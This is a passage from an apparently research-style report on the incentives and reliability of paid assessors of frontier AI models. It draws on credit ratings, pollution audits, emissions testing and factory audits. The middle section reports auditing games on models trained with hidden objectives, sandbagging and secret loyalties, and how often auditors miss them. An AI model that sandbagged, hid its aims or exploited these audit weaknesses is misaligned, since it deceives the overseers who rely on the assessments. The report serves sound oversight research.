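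In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley take the opposite view of the effect of issuers paying for ratings. In their model, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even when issuers pay. They put more of the blame for distorted ratings on regulators' reliance on ratings. This matters for AI because a developer would pay for a sign-off that brought legal protection even if no reader believed it. But Cole and Cooley also find that reputation does not remove the distortion that arises because buyers need not reveal the ratings they pay for.

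### Shopping for opinions

A buyer who can keep ratings private can get several and publish only the best, which misleads the public even if every assessor is honest.

If five assessors each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, the chance that all five reject it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. A developer that publishes only a favourable report therefore has a 67% chance of getting a published pass for an unsafe model, even if nobody lies. The chance is the same if the developer goes to the five assessors one after another and stops at the first pass.

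If each assessor passes 95% of safe models, a safe model is almost certain to get at least one pass. The likelihood ratio of the published pass falls from 4.75 to about 1.5. A reader who began 80% confident that the model was safe should end up about 86% confident if they know about the shopping, but will end up 95% confident if they think the developer consulted only one assessor. The harm comes from this gap. It would close if the developer disclosed every engagement, because four published rejections would far outweigh the single pass.

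Shopping among assessors raises the chance of a pass only if they can disagree. If all five used the same test and made the same mistakes, an unsafe model's chance of a pass would stay at 20%. Independence between assessors therefore makes shopping more effective, even though it also makes several published sign-offs more convincing.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, by Skreta and Veldkamp, models this mechanism. Each agency in the model gives an unbiased estimate of an asset's value, and the issuer sees several ratings before disclosing only the most favourable. Ratings of simple assets are close together, so the issuer gains little by shopping, but ratings of complex assets vary more, which biases the published ratings upwards. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that the increase in asset complexity could explain why ratings inflation appeared so late, even though the conflict of interest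 dates from the 1970s, when issuers began paying for ratings.

Suppose, for example, that an asset deserves a score of 60 and each agency's score varies around that figure in a bell curve. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is 5 points, the highest of five scores will average about 66. If it is 20 points, the highest of five will average about 83, and the highest of ten about 91. More competition therefore inflates the published score further, as Skreta and Veldkamp also find. Assessments of whether an AI model would deceive its overseers resemble the complex assets more than the simple ones, because researchers have not agreed how to measure it.

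Skreta and Veldkamp considered having investors commission the ratings instead. This reduces the bias but could cause the market for information to collapse, presumably because each investor would rather wait for another to pay. Users of AI models would have the same incentive to wait.

Selection can also tilt verdicts when no report is hidden. Suppose every assessor reports honestly, but half are strict and approve 20% of unsafe models, while the other half are lenient and approve 80%. If developers of unsafe models rehire only the assessors that passed them, 80% of the rehired assessors will be lenient after one round and 94% after two, even though no assessor has changed its standards. An assessor's honesty is therefore poor evidence that payment hasn't affected the verdicts readers see.

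### Capture without payment

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire their own regulation and shape it for their benefit. Scholars have since paid more attention to influences that involve no payment. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) lists several routes to capture besides outright corruption, including professional networks that overlap with the industry's and dependence on information the industry supplies.

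An assessor that depends on the developer for information can reach the wrong conclusion even if it is honest and reasons perfectly. The developer knows which tests it ran, which ones looked worrying and which documents would lead an outsider to them, so it can show the assessor a favourable selection. The assessor can correct for this only if it knows that the developer selected the evidence, and checking that requires access that the developer controls.

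Career prospects affect individuals more than organisations. If a job at a developer would pay a tester 300,000 dollars a year more for five years, and a harsh finding would cut the chance of getting it by ten percentage points, then the finding costs the tester 150,000 dollars in expected pay. If the tester softened the finding and this were exposed, the loss would fall mostly on the testing organisation. An organisation can therefore satisfy the condition for truthful reporting while the person who drafts its report does not. It is uncertain whether harsh findings hurt a tester's prospects, because finding a serious fault also demonstrates skill that a developer would want to hire.

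Shared outlook, which scholars often discuss as cultural capture, is the hardest influence to deter. People who trained together, read the same work and admire the same colleagues may come to agree about which risks are serious. If evidence is ten times as likely when a model is unsafe as when it is safe, an assessor who began 80% confident that the model was safe would drop to 29%, while one who began 95% confident would drop only to 66%. If both sign off whenever safety seems more likely than not, only the second will approve the model. A bigger fine for hiding faults would not change that decision, because the second assessor has hidden nothing, but adding a reviewer from outside the same circle might change it.

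Distance from developers also has drawbacks. Hadfield and Clark argue that the people who have worked most closely with a technology are often best placed to find ways of regulating it. Their examples include engineers of autonomous vehicles and the scientists and compliance staff of medical device companies, who see early how AI disrupts existing rules. Hadfield and Clark want a market that encourages such people to move from developers to independent regulators and bring their knowledge with them.

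A close assessor can inform the public better than a distant one even if it suppresses some of what it finds. In a hypothetical case, a distant assessor finds 30% of serious faults and reports them all, while a close assessor finds 80% and reports three-quarters of those, so the public learns of 60%. The close assessor would have to suppress more than five-eighths of what it found before the public learned less from it than from the distant one. But this comparison counts all faults equally. If the close assessor suppresses the faults that would delay a launch, it could report more faults and still leave the public worse informed about the danger that matters most.

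### Models of private AI oversight

Hadfield and Clark (Clark works at Anthropic) propose to keep the expertise of private assessors while making them answer to governments. In their "regulatory markets", a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. Developers must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and licensing is supposed to stop them from competing on leniency. For biological weapons, for example, an expert group would license red-teaming companies whose work gives high confidence that a model will not help non-state attackers produce dangerous toxins.

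Hadfield and Clark's proposal is an argument about institutions, without equations, and they say it depends on several conditions. The market needs enough developers to support several regulators, which is doubtful if only two or three companies build a given kind of AI. The threat to revoke a licence has to be realistic. Above all, the government must be able and willing to check results, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning of what happens otherwise. The arrangement could leave a government with five or ten regulators to watch instead of a thousand companies, and it would give rival regulators a reason to report one another's cheating.

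Their condition about checking results is much easier to meet for accidents than for catastrophes. A government can count crashes per mile, but it cannot wait for biological attacks to find out which red team tested poorly. For catastrophes, the expert group would have to judge the quality of the testing, and it might depend on information from industry to do so. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also objects that current licensing proposals typically let developers select and pay their verifiers.

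*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to pay private regulators. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing well. In the model, AI companies race for a large prize and can move faster by skipping safety work, at some risk of disaster. Each regulator either spends 1 unit on detection that catches 60% of unsafe companies, or spends nothing and catches none. Companies see this choice before they decide how to behave, and a company that is caught has to slow down.

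A "bounty" scheme, which pays regulators for each unsafe company they catch, fails because companies behave safely when regulators invest. The regulators then catch nobody, earn no bounties and lose the 1 unit they invested. They learn to stop investing, and the companies return to unsafe work. A "vigilant" scheme pays every regulator 1.2 units but withdraws the money if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. A careful regulator that deters its companies keeps 0.2 after its investment, while a careless one gets nothing. Most of this scheme's benefit appears where companies would otherwise skip safety work that society wants. Even there, some companies become safe out of habit, regulators relax, and unsafe behaviour returns.

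The researchers also found that a regulatory market avoids more unnecessary regulation than a government enforcing the rules directly, but the government is better at eliminating unsafe behaviour where safety is worth its cost. Their baseline includes only harm to the company that caused the disaster. When they added large harms to the rest of society, overregulation mattered much less, so the market's main advantage is weaker for the most dangerous models.

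Bova and colleagues discuss capture but do not model it, and they assume that the government always learns when a careless regulator has missed something. Without that assumption, the condition for truthful reporting applies again. If the government discovers only a fraction *d* of the misses, a careless regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time, so careful work is worthwhile only if the payment multiplied by *d* exceeds the 1 unit that such work costs. At a payment of 1.2, the government has to discover more than 83% of misses. If it discovers 10%, the payment has to exceed 10. Any reward that companies offer for leniency raises the requirement further, and the researchers expect companies to pay more to regulators who are likely to judge them favourably.

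Bova, Di Stefano and Han also helped to write two models of journalists and commentators as watchdogs, so the three studies share many assumptions and their agreement is not independent support. In Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, a commentator can pay to investigate and always get the answer right, or save the money and guess. Investigation is worthwhile if

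share of users who listen × chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating

If a commentator gains 1 for being right and loses 1 for being wrong, guesses wrongly half the time, and gives up 0.5 of the payoff to investigate, they investigate only when more than half of users listen. When the researchers assumed that commentators always report accurately on developers, safe development and user trust emerged without strict government regulation. When they let commentators follow their own interests, and made both the reward for accuracy and the penalty for error low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. The reward and penalty work only if the audience eventually learns who was right. Reputation has the same weakness when disasters are rare.

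*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) leaves the government out of its model. Users can adopt every AI product, adopt none, follow a free source that guesses, or pay for one that is usually right. In the main example, the paid source is 90% accurate, each sale is worth 0.4 to a developer, and developing safely costs the developer 0.1. These payoffs imply that a developer gains by being safe only if at least 31% of users follow the paid source. Even if all users follow it, the source must be more than 62.5% accurate for the developer to gain by being safe.

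In this model, when most products are safe, users stop paying for information and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then move in, and the paid source becomes valuable again. The researchers tried more than a million starting points, and from 38.6% of them the system never entered this cycle and collapsed into unsafe products that nobody used. Simulations with smaller populations, in which people occasionally try a new strategy at random, could escape the collapse. The model covers only harm to the person who uses the product, and it assumes that the paid source makes random errors that favour nobody.

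Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave bias for future work, but their payoffs allow a simple extension. If a source approves some share of safe products and a smaller share of unsafe ones, the developer's reward for safety is the difference between the shares multiplied by the value of a sale. When a sale is worth 0.4 and every user follows the source, approving 95% of safe products and 80% of unsafe ones gives a reward of 0.06, which is less than the 0.1 that safety costs. Approving 99% and 60% gives a reward of 0.156, which exceeds that cost. A friendly assessor can therefore still give a developer a reason to make its products safe, as long as it refuses enough unsafe ones and users act on its refusals.

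## Controlled experiments on auditors and on their readers

The theory predicts that an auditor will report more faults if the company under audit cannot choose it, pay it or count on a false report going unnoticed. Economists have tested this in a real market, though for pollution audits, not AI. A useful sign-off also requires that the auditor can find hidden faults and that readers draw the right conclusion from what the auditor or developer publishes or withholds. Other experiments bear on these two conditions.

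### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with that regulator, that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

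Under the old system, audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet factories, auditors and regulators all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

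The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treatment group they made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
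- Engineering colleges took their own measurements to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits that usually came within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this could happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

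Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. They placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, a narrow band where a factory complies without looking suspiciously clean. In the re-checks, only 19% were in that band and 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported that about 84% of readings met the limit, but in the re-checks 56% did. The researchers used the difference, 29% of all readings, to measure false reports of compliance.

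The treatment reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, which made a favourable report much stronger evidence of compliance. Under the old system, a reader could be 56% confident that a pollutant was within the limit before seeing the auditor's report, and about 66% confident after a favourable one. In the treatment group, a favourable report raised that confidence from about 62% to about 92%. The likelihood ratio of a favourable report rose from roughly 1.5 to roughly 7. These calculations assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, so they show the best case for the reports' reliability.

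Part of the gap under the old system may have arisen even if auditors reported honestly, because they arranged their visits in advance while the re-checks were unannounced. A factory could therefore run its filters harder on the day of an audit. But auditors in both groups arranged their visits the same way, so this cannot easily explain why the gap shrank so much in the treatment group.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment factories, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. A stricter comparison, which also took account of the re-checks, pointed the same way but was too imprecise to exclude chance. A firm might also have sent different teams to the two kinds of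 factory. Even so, the result suggests that an assessor's good record in one engagement is weak evidence of how it will behave in another with different terms.

Factories in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the control group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average also depends partly on a few control factories with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

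The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against factories that exceeded a limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of those against factories less than 50% above it. More honest audits therefore gave factories a strong reason to cut pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on high readings.

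The researchers applied the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, pooled pay, the higher fee, the re-checks and the accuracy bonus. The bonus started a year after the other changes, which gives a clue to its effect. Reported pollution at treatment factories fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise that timing, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

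The parts probably also depend on one another. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors would have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency even with re-checks. If nobody had checked the readings, auditors could have pocketed the higher fee or accepted a side payment from the factory. In the condition for truthful reporting, random assignment reduced the value of the client's goodwill, and re-checks raised the chance of exposure. If a college selected each visit for re-checking independently, an auditor who falsified readings on ten visits would have had an 89% chance of being re-checked on at least one. With the bonus, a poor match with the re-check could also cost the auditor up to 17,500 rupees per audit.

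Duflo and her co-authors tentatively estimate that the reform had gross costs of about 1,300 dollars per factory and benefits of about 7,300. But it lasted only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

This is the best available evidence that the way an auditor is chosen, paid and checked can change what it reports, but the size of the effect may not carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors competed on price and often charged less than an honest audit cost, whereas METR takes no fee. The colleges could also check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, and no comparable instrument exists for a model's hidden aims. Duflo and her co-authors suggest that longer assignments may be better in complex settings, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. This would apply to assessors who work inside an AI company, but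 longer assignments would also give them more time to grow close to the company.

### Whether auditors can find a planted fault

Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution, but an AI assessor may be willing to report a fault and still be unable to find it. Researchers test whether auditors can find faults with blind auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a fault and another tries to discover it without knowing what it is. The organisers know what the fault is, so they can score the auditors.

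Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. This is encouraging, but the game used only one model, which was faulty, so it didn't measure how often the same teams would have judged a sound model faulty.

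*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from sound ones. A sandbagging model hides its true abilities during a test, which could lead an assessor to call a dangerous model harmless. The organisers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, prepared five models for a team of three or four auditors to examine. Two were sandbagging, and three were sound but had harmless oddities.

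In the first phase, the auditors could question the models, study their answers and examine their internal activity, but could not train them. After up to 160 person-hours, they had classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three sound models and one of the two sandbaggers, so a sign-off based on their work would have cleared only the other sandbagger.

In the second phase, with up to 80 more person-hours, the auditors could also train the models on a few correct answers to see whether performance jumped. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They would have scored the same by calling every model a sandbagger. Training sometimes also improved the models that were not sandbagging, so a jump did not prove that a model had been.

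Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and five models are too few to estimate a general error rate. The organisers were also trying to defeat the auditors, so the game resembles auditing a malicious developer more than auditing one that made an honest mistake. In an easier practice round, simpler methods mostly worked, though the auditors again missed one sandbagger.

Games with human auditors are expensive, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Researchers have therefore built automated auditors, which are AI agents that question a model, use testing tools and propose what is wrong with it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such an agent on the model from the game by Marks and his co-authors. With chat access, data analysis and tools for examining the model's internal workings, the agent solved the game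 in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If attempts failed for unrelated reasons, four attempts would have had about a 43% chance of including a success, so many of the agents were probably making the same mistakes.

AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain circumstances. An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the planted behaviour in each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

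With ordinary chat access, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did best when a second AI model wrote varied prompts for it, succeeding between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time, depending on the technique. Access to a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but never matched these results. One tool, which altered the internal activity to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then reported faults they did not have.

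| Test | What the auditor could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Questions, answers and internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same, plus training the models | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Chat, data analysis and internal workings | 13% of single attempts; 42% with many agents pooled |
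| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat | 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, plus varied prompts from a second AI | 51.6% to 58.0% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, plus altering the model to be more honest | 22.3% of attempts |

Rows from different studies are not comparable because their models and scoring differ. Within each study, more access sometimes helped, but the auditor also had to use it well. In one AuditBench case, the automated auditor received summaries that directly described a model growing more enthusiastic as conversations went on. It misclassified this as flattery and missed the planted behaviour. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise the access it gave an assessor even if the assessor gained little from it.

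The right method can matter more than the amount of access. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. The automated auditor rarely found it through chat alone, and none of the tools for examining the model's internal activity helped. Having the model write the user's messages revealed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

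An auditor's prior knowledge also affects the detection rate. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could see only a model's outputs detected a planted loyalty 0% of the time with five standard techniques. The rate rose only modestly once they knew whom the model served.

These rates limit how reassuring it can be when an auditor finds nothing. Suppose an auditor finds a planted behaviour 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 in favour of the model having no such behaviour, and would raise a reader's confidence in that from 80% to about 90%. On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and at that rate the same reader's confidence would rise only to about 84%. Both figures overstate the reassurance, because a real assessor who produced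 ten guesses would still have to decide which, if any, was right.

The rates could change with a different auditor or different faults. AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as its auditor, and current models may well find more. But the faults may also have been unusually easy to find, because the researchers planted them with narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that faults which emerge more diffusely could be harder to detect, and nobody yet knows which planted faults best resemble real ones.

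Planted faults could also be used to check auditors, much as the colleges checked them in Gujarat. Duflo and her co-authors cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever relies on a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a government or standards body could occasionally give an assessor a model with a known fault. Anthropic has tried a version of this on a lightweight form of its own pre-release audit. A human auditor with an automated assistant had to distinguish three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work from two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide, so this was a test of basic competence.

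A check of this kind would measure an assessor's skill better than its independence. An assessor who knows that some models contain planted faults has a strong incentive to report what it finds, because the report might be part of a test. To learn whether the assessor softens its findings about a real client, the organisers would have to disguise the planted fault as an ordinary one in an ordinary engagement.

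### Whether readers treat silence as bad news

Even an able and honest assessor cannot help readers who misread the absence of a report. The unravelling argument works only if readers treat silence as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do, using a simple laboratory game in which a sender decides whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acts.

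Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so senders who stayed silent were mostly right to expect that it would benefit them.

Feedback could change this. Suppose again that developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but that readers assume a silent developer scored 40. Every developer below 40 then gains by staying silent. Those developers score 20 on average, so readers overrate them by an average of 20 points. If readers later learned the hidden scores, they would lower their assumption to 20, and developers between 20 and 40 would start to publish. Another round of feedback would lower the assumption to 10. Without feedback,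 readers could go on assuming 40 indefinitely.

Readers of AI safety reports get very little of this feedback, because withheld assessments rarely become public later. Many readers would probably react less to a known but unpublished assessment than Bayes' rule requires. A public register of assessments would therefore work better if it stated that a developer had received a result and chosen not to publish it, rather than leaving readers to notice the gap.

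The experiment has limits as a guide to AI. A journalist or government buyer who follows the field has more experience than a participant in an unfamiliar game, and may be more suspicious. But the game is also simpler than a real announcement, where a developer can leave out one result and include pages of favourable ones.

### Seals, certificates and warnings

Many people will see only a short label that summarises an assessment, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether such labels increase trust in AI. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels raised users' trust in AI and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of an increase. Research on labels in online shopping has also had mixed results. One team found no effect at first, then reported a strong one years later.

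The failures may have occurred because participants did not recognise or understand the label, as *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) suggests of an earlier study. Another possible reason is that a label adds nothing when people already trust the system enough. *Bridging the Communication Gap* also notes that labels may do little to raise trust in systems that people strongly distrust. If so, a certificate would influence opinions of a moderately trusted product more than opinions of a famous model with firm admirers and opponents.

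*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment, with a plan the researchers committed to in advance, on 2,610 participants. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three labels on a sycophantic AI, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. The mildest label said only that the system was an AI, the next said that it was sycophantic, and the most severe also described the effects of sycophancy.

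The mildest label made no detectable difference. The two stronger ones lowered participants' trust in the AI's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and their trust in its performance by 0.11. These effects are small. At a reduction of 0.18, about 57% of the people who saw no label trusted the AI more than the typical person who saw one. The labels had even less effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people. Participants could trust the AI less and still be influenced by it, so a survey of trust is a poor guide to whether published criticism has changed behaviour.

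More trust is not the right goal for a sign-off, since a lenient assessor's approval deserves little trust. The warning experiment varied how severe the label was, but not who issued it or paid for it. Researchers could test whether readers notice such details by showing everyone the same favourable verdict and varying the small print. Only some readers would learn that the developer paid the assessor, or that the review left out biological weapons. If those readers trusted the model as much as the others did, disclosing conflicts of interest and scope limits would be doing little to protect readers.

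No experiment has yet randomised how the assessors of frontier models are chosen or paid. The Gujarat study measured the effect of a reform on auditors in a different trade, and the blind games tested auditors' skill without giving them a client to please. There are far too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat design, which needed hundreds of factories, but researchers could randomise the auditors instead. They could give many teams models with planted faults, let a company with a stake in the verdict choose and pay half of the teams, pay the rest from a common pool, and count the faults that each group found and reported. For now, most of the evidence on how being paid by a client affects an assessor's judgement comes from industries where clients have paid inspectors for decades.

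## Studies of paid inspectors and reviewers in other fields

### Who pays for a bond rating

Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), kept charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this difference in who paid to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

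While S&P still charged investors, it rated the bonds lower than Moody's did. After it switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise cut the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

The comparison with Moody's rules out a general change in bond quality, but not some other change inside S&P at the same time. Such a coincidence is less likely because S&P's ratings rose only where it had more reason to please the issuer, on bonds that probably brought in higher fees or that had lower credit quality.

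The study shows that ratings moved towards what the new payers wanted, but not which ratings were more accurate. Some investors also gain from a generous rating on a bond that pays well, because they must hold more capital against poorly rated bonds. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Charging the users of AI models for assessments could similarly replace one bias with another, because a company that has already built its products on a model would rather not hear that the model is unsafe.

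### Competition among inspectors

A third rating agency, Fitch, issued fewer than a tenth of bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study how S&P and Moody's responded to Fitch's growth between 1995 and 2006.

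Where Fitch gained market share, its rivals issued higher ratings. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine when the researchers compared each firm only with itself and allowed for its finances. Ratings also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade. That ratio fell to 2.2 when Fitch's share was high. If half of all firms were investment grade and 2% of all firms defaulted, this fall would mean that the default rate among investment-grade firms rose from about 0.5% to 1.25%.

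The main threat to this result is that Fitch may have grown fastest where ratings were already getting worse for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Accounting figures also predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so firms there were not harder to judge. Opinion shopping is an unlikely explanation because S&P and Moody's rate nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition probably weakened the incentive to be accurate by reducing the future profits from a good reputation.

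Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. They used a different correction for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Research on government bonds is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also presents evidence that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business. The effect of competition on ratings is therefore less certain than the effect of who pays.

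Competition may also work differently where errors are found sooner. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found benefits from competition among stock analysts, who make short-term predictions and are paid indirectly by investors. In contrast, many corporate bonds are first rated ten or even 20 years before they mature.

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price but can attract customers by passing their cars. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, allowing for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage.

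Each additional rival was associated with a rise in the pass rate of 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on which factors the researchers controlled for. Since 7% of cars failed, even the lowest estimate means that one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

Garages tend to cluster in certain places, and drivers there might simply look after their cars better. Three further comparisons make this unlikely:

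- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- The effect appeared in cars from model years up to 2000, for which the rules left more room to cheat, and almost vanished in newer ones.
- Owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to switch garages, got no extra leniency.

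The study still has to infer leniency from pass rates, because nobody measured the same cars again.

The garages had good reason to be lenient. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year. Repairs and servicing could be worth more than 2,000 dollars a year, compared with a test fee of 11 or 27 dollars. The inspectors mostly earned hourly wages and rarely took bribes. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research in which inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new garage. An AI assessor's staff could likewise adapt to what their employer needs, even with no personal stake in the verdict.

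Leniency also persisted despite enforcement. In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and covert checks on garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Other studies, which looked at an older test in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed. Even if every clean car passed, the likelihood ratio of a pass from such garages would be no higher than 5, and could be as low as 2.

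A fixed fee alone does not keep inspectors impartial. The reform in Gujarat combined a flat fee with random assignment, while New York fixed the fee but let drivers choose their inspector. If AI assessors all charged the same fee, or none, developers could still choose the ones most likely to approve their models.

### Who audits a factory

Brands that buy from factories in other countries often hire auditors to look for problems such as child labour and blocked fire exits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

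| Difference between audits | Change in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all female instead of all male | 6% more |
| The team was mixed instead of all male | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken nine courses instead of two | About one more violation |

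These differences are modest, and the researchers did not assign teams at random. The auditing company told them that it chose teams mainly by language and availability, which makes serious bias less likely. Factories also tend to improve after each audit, which could make returning auditors look lenient, but the researchers controlled for the number of previous audits. More seriously, nobody reinspected the factories to check the audits' accuracy, so a team that records more violations may be more thorough or may be stricter about trivial ones.

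The effect of payment looks small beside the result in Gujarat, where the reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. But one company did all the audits in the payment study, so it could not measure the effect of suppliers switching to a more lenient auditor. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that letting a company pay its assessor does less damage than letting it replace the assessor.

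Auditors' training also mattered. Seven more training courses were associated with a larger change in recorded violations than a switch in who paid. In another study of thousands of audits, Short and colleagues found that working conditions improved more when auditors were highly trained or the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, especially when both were true. Suppliers also improved more when they and their buyers had more to lose from public exposure.

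Individual errors can be disastrous even when average effects are modest. In August 2012, auditors certified that Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, met SA8000, a standard for working conditions created by the nonprofit Social Accountability International. A few weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers. Short and colleagues note that locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard, trapped some of the victims.

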